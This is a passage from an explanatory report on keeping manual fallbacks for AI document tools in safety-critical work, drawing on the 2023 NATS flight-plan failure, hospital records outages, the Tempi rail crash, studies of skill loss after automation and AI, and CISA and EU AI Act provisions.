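- the question, the time and the user, so that the plant knows whom to contact
- the exact answer on the screen, because a language model may word it differently if someone asks again
- every document in the results, with its revision and rank
- the versions of the language model, search software and index, so that the plant can tell which answers a fault could have affected
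- the sources that the user opened
- the number of the work order or engineering report for which the user needed the answer.

Suppose the program that adds new documents to the assistant stopped on 3 April. On 10 April the plant issued a new procedure that cut the pump's limit from 60 minutes to 30. On 1 June somebody notices that the assistant still gives 60. The plant can search the log for answers since 10 April that drew on the old revision. If it finds 22, and nine have work order numbers, engineers can start with those nine and check whether anyone ran the pump for too long. For the other 13, they have to ask the users, who may not remember what they did with the answer.

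The record of opened sources helps to set priorities. But the cited procedure also gives the old limit, so opening it would not have revealed the error. Only people who opened the new revision some other way can be cleared on the basis of this record.

Finding work affected by missing documents requires a different method. A failure report filed on 20 April would not appear in any results until June, so searching the log for it finds nothing. The plant has to repair the index, rerun the logged questions and compare the new results with the old ones. If a relevant report appears only in the new results, someone should review the work based on the old ones. This only works if the log contains the original questions and the full lists of results, not just the answers.

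Even a full log covers only what happened inside the tool. An engineer may paste a summary into a report that colleagues use for years, or tell a maintenance crew the answer. Giving each answer a reference number and requiring staff to copy that number into the work record would make the pasted summaries traceable. The plant would also have to keep the logs for as long as the work can affect safety, which may be decades for a change to reactor equipment.

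## Doing the work by hand: time, staff and errors

Once workers stop using a tool, they have to do its work themselves, at human speed. No nuclear plant or hospital appears to have published an account of losing an AI document tool and carrying on without it. The best evidence comes from air traffic control, hospitals and railways, where people have had to do the work of conventional automation by hand under pressure.

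### The UK flight-plan failure

NATS, which controls civilian air traffic en route over the UK, lost its automatic flight-plan processing on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for UK aviation. Almost every flight has to file a plan, and the software works out which part of the route crosses UK airspace and passes that part on for display to controllers.

That morning the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what went wrong. To find where the flight would leave UK airspace, the software looked for a waypoint, a named point on the route, that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France, but in the original plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software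 therefore calculated that the flight left UK airspace long before entering it, and shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The software had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering this combination.

Staff received alerts immediately and knew how to use the manual procedure, but they could not enter flight plans fast enough by hand. In a busy hour the software processed 700 to 800 plans, while staff could enter about 60 using seven terminals at the control centre in Swanwick. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter full plans.

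Until 2004, NATS staff did much of this work by hand. By 2023, they normally used the manual procedure to correct the few plans that the software rejected, and NATS had only enough terminals and trained staff for that. It could manually process less than a tenth of the volume that the airspace needed.

### How a backlog grows

When work arrives faster than people can do it, the unfinished part grows steadily:

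backlog = (arrival rate − manual rate) × time

With 800 plans arriving each hour and staff entering 60, the backlog grows by 740 an hour. Automatic processing stopped at 08:32 and resumed at 14:27, so at those rates the backlog would have reached about 4,400 plans. To prevent that, an operator can add staff, shorten the outage or reduce the work coming in.

Adding staff helps little unless the operator adds a great many. Doubling the manual rate to 120 plans an hour would still have left a backlog of about 4,000. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the software's capacity would require rostering about 200 extra people for the busiest seven months of the year, costing £10.75 million annually. Even then, 160 plans an hour would go unprocessed, or about 950 over the outage.

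NATS also argued that so much manual entry would raise the error rate to an unsafe level. Even at the same error rate, more entries would mean more errors. If staff made a mistake in 1% of plans (an invented value), controllers would receive about six wrong plans an hour at the higher volume, compared with fewer than one at 60 plans an hour. The review accepted that manual entry on this scale wasn't justified on safety or cost grounds, but told NATS to look for smaller improvements.

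Shortening the outage would have been more effective. Much of the six hours was spent reaching people who understood the fault. The engineers on site had broad knowledge of 50 to 60 systems. The engineer who specialised in this one was on call at home, because NATS planned its engineering roster around maintenance work and did no maintenance on bank holidays. That engineer took an hour and a half to arrive, and restarting the system didn't help. NATS contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer found a remedy within about half an hour.

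Getting the same help three hours earlier would have avoided a backlog of about 2,200 plans, at 740 an hour. The staff had followed the escalation procedure, but the procedure set few time limits for moving to the next level of support. In its report on the incident, NATS concluded that contacting the manufacturer earlier would most likely have ended the failure sooner.

### Cutting traffic to match the staff

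NATS prevented an unmanageable backlog by reducing the work coming in. It had some time to do this because the system that supplies controllers with flight data always holds plans for the next four hours. But that data began to go out of date as soon as automatic processing stopped, since aircraft change speed, route and height. So staff used most of their manual capacity to update the data for flights already in the air and had little left for new flights.

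NATS had to announce traffic limits about two hours into the four hours covered by its stored flight plans, because many of the aircraft due at the end of that period would take off long before they reached UK airspace. It found that its teams had disagreed about how much time the stored plans gave them, and some had expected to need limits only towards the end of the four hours. Storing more hours of plans would have helped little, because staff would have had more outdated data to correct.

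| Limit in force from | Flights allowed per hour | Flight data available to controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 | Stored plans, with manual updates |
| 12:30 | 60 | The last of the stored plans, with manual updates |
| 13:00 | 30 | Manually entered plans only |

The first limit allowed about three-quarters of the expected traffic. The last limit was half the number of plans that staff could enter in an hour, partly because NATS couldn't control all of the incoming work. The limits didn't apply to aircraft already in the air or to those leaving airports outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. As the failure went on, adjacent control centres sent more and more messages about aircraft that were due within 30 to 40 minutes but for which NATS had no current plans. Airlines also tend to change more plans during a disruption to get around it. An operator that uses a normal day's arrival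 rate in the backlog formula may therefore underestimate the work.

The review found no safety incidents in the air as a direct result of the failure, but more than 700,000 passengers faced cancellations or delays. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them, and 95,000 waited more than three hours. The review estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. In effect, the backlog moved from the flight-plan desks to the airports, where it took until the following weekend to clear.

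Some passengers also came to harm, even though there were no air safety incidents. Some stranded passengers had packed their medicines in suitcases they could no longer reach. One disabled passenger, delayed for days in Portugal without proper assistance, was in considerable pain by the time she got home. An operator that judges a fallback only by how well it controls the hazard it was meant for will miss this kind of harm.

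### Hospitals on paper

A hospital can postpone routine operations, but it has much less control than NATS over how much urgent work arrives. When its electronic records fail, staff have to keep treating patients while they move to paper, and copying information can introduce errors. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, studied an unplanned failure in the critical care unit of a London teaching hospital. They compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts, but the timing of the failure prevented them from doing so consistently. Critical care staff also make medication errors when the computers work, so the count doesn't show how many errors the switch caused.

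Working on paper also removes checks that software can make automatically, such as comparing a new prescription with the patient's recorded allergies or confirming that a blood sample belongs to the right person. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* (2026), an interview study with laboratory experts in Austria, points out that manual re-entry during a failure makes errors more likely, and the missing electronic checks make them harder to detect.

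Staff work more slowly by hand, even when they make no errors. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* (2020), a review of earlier research, cites a comparison of surgical patients who had treatment while electronic records were down with patients who didn't. Patients treated during the downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery. At that rate, an operating room with eight hours of operations planned would overrun by 48 minutes, so the last patient might have to wait for another day.

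Having a written downtime procedure doesn't guarantee that staff use it. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 reports of safety events and found 76 that explicitly involved an electronic records failure. In 46% of these, the hospital had no downtime procedure for the task or staff didn't follow it. Only 28% described staff carrying out the procedure successfully. Staff file such reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often downtime goes smoothly, but they do suggest that operators shouldn't count a written procedure alone as a working fallback.

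*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (2024) describes a planned shutdown under much better conditions. A hospital with 1,936 inpatients turned off its main system for 90 minutes, starting at 2 a.m., after warning every department. Staff had one emergency program for looking up records and another for prescriptions. They issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete. Everyone knew when the shutdown would end, and the fallback was simpler software instead of paper. Few requests arrived at that hour, so the test is weak evidence of how staff would manage if the system failed on a weekday morning.

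Unplanned failures can last far longer. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019) examines a breakdown that lasted several days, with no clear timetable for repair, across a Swedish county with 457,000 inhabitants and three emergency departments. According to the study, the medical literature seldom describes such events. In *Electronic Health Record-Related Safety Concerns*, a 2016 survey of hospitals that had fully adopted electronic records, almost half of the respondents rated a long loss of the records as a severe risk, especially in emergency and critical care.

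A fallback can also run out of supplies. In June 2024 a ransomware attack disabled systems at Synnovis, a laboratory company that serves several London hospitals, which made matching blood to patients much slower. The hospitals relied more heavily on type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients without waiting for a full match, and the NHS had to appeal for donors. The next month, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at many hospitals on the same day. In an outage like that, a plan to send patients to a neighbouring hospital can be less useful because that hospital may also be working on paper.

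### Manual working without protection at Tempi

In February 2023 a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on near Tempi in Greece, killing 57 people. Accou (2025) sets out the causes in *Learning from the Tempi accident*, a presentation for the EU's railway agency. The station master set the passenger train's route by hand instead of using the automated method, and forgot to return a pair of switches to the main position. The train crossed to the opposite track without anyone noticing.

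The automated method would have set the switches as part of the route, so the station master wouldn't have had to remember them. Setting them by hand was also harder because the control panel could confuse less experienced staff, such as this station master. Technical faults had created extra tasks, and there was an exceptional number of calls, many unrelated to controlling trains. The workplace made it impossible to talk to people and watch the traffic at the same time. The station master was also partly occupied with correcting an earlier mistake.

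Other people could still have caught the error. The driver was given permission by radio to leave, but staff generally didn't keep to the prescribed wording for such messages, which makes misunderstandings harder to detect. The switches were set in a way that conflicted with the order, but drivers were used to running on the opposite track, so this didn't stand out as a warning.

The station master at Tempi could have used the automated method, so this isn't a case of people taking over from a tool that had just failed. But it shows how dangerous manual work can be when the operator changes nothing else to make up for the missing protection. NATS cut traffic to a level its staff could handle, whereas the Greek railway had no arrangements for lowering the maximum speed to suit the condition of its signalling, and no guarantee that station masters were competent in all conditions. Accou describes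 a strong belief within the organisation that strict rule-following could control every risk. People who write manual procedures rely on the same belief if they assume that a busy worker will remember every step.

An operator that plans to work without an AI tool needs to list the checks the tool makes as well as the tasks it performs. For example, a document assistant might hide superseded procedures, while the old database lists every revision. A worker who returns to the database has to check which revision is current, and may have lost the habit of doing so. The fallback instructions should make that check a separate step and, for safety-related work, have a second person confirm it.

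### When a document search can wait

Returning to manual searching at Diablo Canyon would add little work per person. PG&E estimated that searching took 15,000 hours a year before the plant had its AI tool. That equals about seven or eight full-time jobs, or less than 12 hours a year for each of the plant's 1,300 workers. Losing the tool for a day would bring back about 41 hours of searching in total, or about two minutes per worker.

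The most important searches can take much longer than the average. According to Utility Dive, a single operational issue at the plant might require "hours or days of work" to search the records for relevant terms and download the data to a spreadsheet. That work would fall on a few people who may also be dealing with the issue itself.

The estimate also describes demand before the plant had the tool. People tend to search more when searching is easy. Suppose workers used to make 60 searches a day at 40 minutes each, and now make 150 a day with the tool (invented values, though the first two roughly match PG&E's total). If the tool fails for five days and workers still have time for 60 manual searches a day, the backlog is:

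(150 − 60) × 5 = 450 searches

Many of those would be questions nobody would have bothered to ask before, and the plant can drop them. The backlog is more serious if the plant has come to depend on the answers, for example by allowing less time to plan each maintenance job. The plant may also no longer have time for 60 searches a day. Maureen Zawalick of PG&E told The Markup that the tool would "shrink that time way down". If the plant gives the saved hours to other work, it has to take them back when the tool fails.

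Whether a delay is dangerous depends on the deadline. An engineer planning to replace a valve during a refuelling shutdown six months away can spend three days on a manual search, and the plant loses only some working time. But if the valve belongs to an emergency cooling system and has just failed, the plant's licence may allow the reactor to run for only 72 hours without it. A 60-hour manual search would then leave the crew 12 hours to make the repair.

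The plant can still safely shut the reactor down when the time runs out, but a shutdown is expensive, so people will feel pressure to finish sooner. The engineer may read the first 20 of 60 reports, find a plausible cause and stop. Stopping early can miss a relevant report, just as a poor search tool can, and the repair may then treat the wrong fault. To prevent this, the engineer should record which reports are unread, and someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should decide whether the repair can go ahead.

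A doctor treating a patient who is bleeding heavily can't wait for a full search of old records. For tasks this urgent, the operator needs to have the essential information ready before the tool fails, for example by keeping a recent printout of each patient's allergies and medicines.

For everything else, the operator can follow NATS's example by reducing the work coming in. A plant could postpone routine maintenance that needs long searches and assign its best searchers to the jobs with the nearest deadlines. It should do this early, because if managers wait for the tool to come back before they postpone anything, the searchers will spend the first hours on whichever requests arrived first.

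### Returning to the tool

NATS kept its traffic limits in place after the software was running again. At 12:58 the manufacturer had NATS move the waiting messages into a separate queue, which isolated the faulty plan. Engineers ran a test batch of plans at 13:26, then checked that the software was processing data accurately. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. NATS began to ease the limits about an hour later and removed the last one at 18:03.

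When NATS isolated the faulty plan, its engineers still didn't know why it had stopped the software. They could restart safely because they had removed the plan and could test whether the others went through. NATS then added a filter to block similar plans, and corrected the software three weeks later. An AI tool that gives wrong answers may be harder to restore this way, because the fault may affect many differently worded questions and engineers can't fix it by removing one of them. The operator would need to test a wider range of questions before putting the tool back into use.

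The disruption also continued after the repair. NATS closed its conference calls with airlines and airports at 15:00, although many of these still had aircraft and crews in the wrong places. Airlines had already cut their evening flights because nobody could tell them when the failure would end. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so, which left much of the restored capacity unused.

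After an outage, hospital staff have to copy everything they recorded on paper into the electronic record before it is safe to rely on. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a painkiller at noon and records it on a paper chart. If the software comes back at one o'clock without that entry, it may show the dose as overdue, and another nurse may give it again. Staff therefore need to know which records are complete. Until a record is complete, the paper chart should stay with the patient and the screen should show a warning.

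Re-entry is another round of copying, so it needs its own check. Mehta and colleagues compared each chart with the electronic prescriptions for their research, and staff could do the same routinely after a failure. They should look for mismatches and for missing entries, such as the result of a blood test that a doctor ordered on paper. Numbering the paper forms in advance makes it easier to notice when one is missing.

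Staff usually have less to re-enter for a document assistant, but its index may be out of date. If the plant issued 120 documents during the outage and the index has grown by only 117 since, three are missing, and the plant should find them before it reopens the tool. Workers should then use the tool to repeat any manual searches that they cut short or that found nothing. If a repeated search finds a report that the manual search missed, the engineer who used the earlier result needs to see it, even if the repair is finished.

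## Keeping the ability to work without the tool

An operator can lose its manual fallback during years in which the tool works well and nobody needs the old method. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem long before modern AI. As Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*, engineers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave people whatever remains. Workers who used to run a process all day now watch it, and take over when something goes wrong. The argument has three steps:

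1. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle the process like a beginner.
2. Workers take over when something is wrong, which makes the remaining manual work harder than the work they used to do.
3. They therefore need more skill than before, but have had less practice.

Mental skills also fade without practice, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Because people rarely step in when automation is most successful, those systems may need the most spending on training.

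Bainbridge wrote about process plants and cockpits, but the same pattern applies to document search. An AI assistant takes over the easy searches through which newcomers used to learn how a plant files its records. People still have to do the searches the tool fails at, such as those involving bad scans or forgotten equipment names.

### Four things that can decay

A fallback needs more than skill. In document work, the skill is almost entirely mental and includes choosing search terms, spotting an old revision and judging when to stop searching.

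Workers also need to know where the records are. An experienced engineer may know that the plant filed its pump reports under the manufacturer's name until 2005. Someone has to write down a fact like that before the last person who knows it retires, because general practice at searching won't recover it.

The old software and paper indexes can become unusable or out of date even if staff keep their skills. A software licence may expire, or the clerk who updates the card index may move to another job and not be replaced. Even a skilled searcher using that index will then miss every document issued after the clerk left.

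Finally, the operator may keep too few people to do the work manually, as NATS did for entering flight plans by hand. Training the existing staff doesn't fix that shortage.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they ever turned off both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to steer) to practise.

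The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. Without either aid, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 assignments during the arrival. They strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in five of 48, compared with one of 48 on autopilot.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the route and had them navigate by radio beacon, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly. But seven misjudged by two nautical miles or more where they had to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended too low. Only one pilot made no errors.

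The pilots also had trouble diagnosing a failure. When the researchers introduced a fault in the altimeter and disabled the automatic warning, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed the faulty instrument away from their assigned altitude. The 12 included all five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters.

The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same test years earlier and there was no comparison group that flew without automation. The airport was also unfamiliar to most of them, and the copilot had been told not to offer advice. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment with a baseline, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

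If an AI document tool fails, most staff will probably still be able to run a query in the old database. Deciding what to search for next when the first results look inadequate is harder, and a test of whether people can log in and run a query won't measure that skill.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most prominent evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date.

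The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

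A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop in detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

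Simple forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Doctors worked without AI in 47% of examinations in the second period, so they were getting plenty of practice. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors who use it perform worse on the days without it. Alternatively, workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection on all days.

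*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian follow-up, found no lasting loss in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. The study covered 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
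| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning during the study could have hidden a loss in that group. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

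*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 matched patients at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in adenoma detection during examinations without AI over three years. The long period makes a lasting loss of skill less likely, but it also gave doctors time to improve for other reasons. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

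The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI and had time to readjust, while the Polish doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others. An outage is more like the Polish situation because it interrupts people who are used to having the tool. If the Polish drop is real, workers could perform poorly on the first day of an outage even if they would recover within a few weeks.

### Experiments on problem-solving and programming

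Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of AI better, though most are short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems online, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. However, the screening for weak solvers had worked less well in the AI group, because people could get the correct answers from the AI. The researchers fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap narrowed, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%.

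People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The participants with AI had probably practised less during the session, and some had lost the will to work through a problem. Those who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect existing differences between them.

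Professionals can also learn less when they use AI on something new. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and weren't significantly faster at the task.

Other trials have not found a loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an AI assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also lists a 2024 null result from Karny and colleagues, who detected neither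 a loss of skill nor any learning that carried over.

People's results with an AI tool don't show how well they can work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people did worse without AI afterwards than their performance with it suggested. No published study appears to have tested how well engineers can search a plant's old records unaided after months with an AI assistant, so a plant would have to measure this itself.

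### Practice, staffing and upkeep

Regular work without the tool is the most direct countermeasure. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended scheduled "AI-off" practice and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without AI. However, the Polish centres already had days without AI, and the study found that detection on those days had fallen. Unaided work may need feedback to be useful, such as a colleague reviewing what the worker missed.

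The main drawback of practising document search by hand is the time it takes. If 30 workers each do one 40-minute search a month, they spend a total of 240 hours a year. In medicine, practising without AI may harm patients. In the second period at the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 without AI than with it. A hospital may therefore prefer to have doctors practise on recorded cases.

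Simulators avoid that risk, but good ones are expensive. Bainbridge thought a very basic simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that teaching fast and accurate reactions took a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies and not only repeat a few standard faults. The pilots who said they practised with puzzling instruments handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because their airlines kept using the same few examples. Workers can practise document searches without a simulator by using the old database with a new question each time.

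Unannounced drills reveal problems that people would fix before an announced one, such as expired passwords or instructions that exist only inside the tool. They also interrupt real work, so a plant could switch the assistant off in one department for a morning, with someone standing by to restore it if an urgent job comes in. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because workers would stop trusting it. These drills should therefore be rare, and staff should learn afterwards that the outage was deliberate.

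Minimum staffing has to allow for people being away. If an outage needs two trained searchers, and each is available on 70% of days (an invented value), the chance of having at least two is:

- 78% with three trained people
- 92% with four
- 99% with six.

This assumes that workers' absences are independent, so the true chances will be lower during holidays or an epidemic. The operator also has to protect these workers' practice time, because employing expert searchers who never search in their routine work looks like an expense that is easy to cut.

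Keeping the old records usable means paying for two systems. Someone has to add every new document to the old index, renew the licence and install security updates. For a quick monthly check, a clerk picks ten documents issued in the past month and tries to find each one without the AI tool. If two are missing, the problem is in the index, and training will not fix it. The plant should also keep a list of the different names people have used for each piece of equipment, with copies outside the AI tool.

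### Proving the fallback before relying on the tool

An operator could refuse to depend on an AI system until staff have shown in an exercise that they can work without it. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026) recommends rehearsing with the AI unavailable, and asks what thirty days without it would reveal about an organisation.

The proposal is good, mainly because an exercise tests people, records and staffing together. A written procedure may rely on a database that half the staff can't log in to, and an exercise will quickly reveal that. It also measures how long the manual work takes, which the operator needs to know to set its deadline for switching and to limit how much urgent work depends on the tool.

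Its main weakness is that it takes place before the tool arrives, when everyone still uses the old method every week and the fallback is at its strongest. A pass then is weak evidence that the same plant could cope five years later. The operator has to repeat the exercise, and should treat the first result as the baseline that Casner and colleagues lacked.

A few passes are also weak evidence that staff can work without the tool. If ten workers all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 10% would take 29 passes and no failures. Like the Beznau exercise, an announced exercise can't show whether staff would notice if the tool failed silently.

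A full exercise isn't always safe or affordable. A busy hospital can't work on paper for three days as a test. It could test one ward at a time, or one task across several wards, but this would miss shortages that appear only when every ward needs the same pharmacist.

### A drill for a document-search tool

The following drill is for a nuclear plant. The numbers are examples, and a plant would set its own according to its deadlines.

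| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Find every report of one valve type failing to close in the past 15 years, and the current procedure for testing it |
| Allowed | The old database, paper files and colleagues, but no AI tool |
| Time limit | Eight hours |
| Answer key | 20 reports, including three that would change the repair, plus the current procedure |
| Pass mark | The current revision of the procedure, all three critical reports and at least 14 of the other 17 |
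| Comparison | Another worker puts the same question to the AI tool, and a reviewer marks both lists against the key |

The time limit should be based on the deadline in the real job. If the repair has to begin within 12 hours, a limit of eight hours leaves some room for the search to start late.

The answer key needs the most care. If the organisers build it with the AI tool, it will leave out whatever the tool can't find, so the tool will get a perfect score. They should read each valve's maintenance history, one work order at a time. This might take two days, which is why the drill uses one valve type and not the whole plant.

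The pass mark is stricter for the critical reports because an average can hide a dangerous omission. If the worker finds 17 of the 20 reports, including all three critical ones, and the tool finds 18 but misses one critical report, the tool has the higher recall but only the worker passes. The plant should then find out why the tool missed that report and whether anyone has relied on a similar search.

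When the worker misses a report that the tool found, the reviewer should find out why. The worker may have chosen poor search terms, run out of time or used an index that didn't contain the report, and each cause needs a different remedy. If both the worker and the tool missed a report, it probably has a bad scan or an unusual name, so someone should correct the record.

A single drill gives a noisy score, since one report changes it by five percentage points. Testing six workers, each on a different question, would give a better estimate. At eight hours for each search and 16 for each answer key, this takes 144 hours a year, plus the reviewer's time. That is about 1% of PG&E's estimate for manual searching at Diablo Canyon. If the average score falls from one year to the next, the plant should increase practice before it expands its use of the tool.

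### Staff who never learned the old method

The word "fallback" is misleading for new staff, because they have no earlier way of working to return to. The pilots kept their hand-flying skills partly because they had learned them thoroughly at the start. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce that early training.

People who learn a task with AI can sometimes still do it well without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI. Those who had trained with AI did better when they later worked independently, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A marker on the screen lets trainees see what a subtle growth looks like. They would learn less from a document assistant, which shows the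 reports it found but not how to find them in the old database.

A plant could have new engineers search by hand before looking at the tool's list. They would get feedback on each search and see early on that the tool misses things too. Ten such searches at 40 minutes each would take about seven hours. An experienced colleague should sit in on some of them to explain the filing habits and equipment names that nobody has written down. Bainbridge pointed out that classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute, because people understand and remember little of it without practical exercises.

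New engineers should pass the drill before they count towards minimum staffing. If only two of the six engineers on a shift have ever used the old database, the plant has only two people for its fallback.

The operator may eventually be better off replacing the old method than continuing to teach it. A plain keyword search over the current documents, on a separate server, would be easier to learn than a 30-year-old database and a set of paper cards. The search wouldn't find everything the old indexes could, so the plant should run the drill on both and transfer any missing records before the last people who understand the cards retire.

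## What regulators and standards require

Operators that drill their staff and maintain an old index do so mostly by choice. A regulator could require that a fallback exists, that someone has the authority to start it, that staff train for it, and that the operator tests it. None of the main AI rules requires all four, and most of them don't apply to document tools.

### Joint guidance on operational technology

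The most direct advice on fallbacks comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which wrote its December 2025 guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries, including Australia, the UK and Germany. The guidance covers operational technology, systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controls of a dam. The agencies advise that any process using AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators' safety and incident plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI.

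Some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in. Under the guidance, operators should agree with the vendor on when they can switch AI features off, and should keep control of the switch. Vendors should also tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice. This warning is particularly useful for silent failures, which the operator's own staff may not have noticed.

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need in an outage. It suggests training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do if the AI is wrong. These checks can expose a silent failure because the evidence doesn't come from the AI. A document assistant has no equivalent sensor, and the nearest substitute is a separate manual search.

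The guidance is weakest on testing. It explains in detail how to test the AI, but doesn't advise operators to rehearse the manual work or measure how long it takes. In its worked example, a fictional company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could do far more damage. The company's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, none of which measures whether staff can still inspect a generator themselves.

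In its voluntary guidance, CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI can hallucinate and may be too unreliable for critical decisions. It expects operators to use language models mainly on business networks, away from the equipment, which is also where a document assistant belongs. The guidance doesn't explain how informing a decision differs from making one, so it is unclear whether the advice against using language models covers summaries that inform safety decisions.

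### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most relevant duties apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Three articles bear on fallbacks:

- Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets the people in charge disregard or override an output and stop the system safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 15, on robustness, requires systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.
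- Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

These articles deal well with the authority to stop using a tool, but less well with what happens next. Backup plans are optional under Article 15, and a second copy of the same software could count as one. That kind of backup didn't help NATS. The training in Article 26 is for overseeing the AI, so a worker could complete it without practising the manual procedure.

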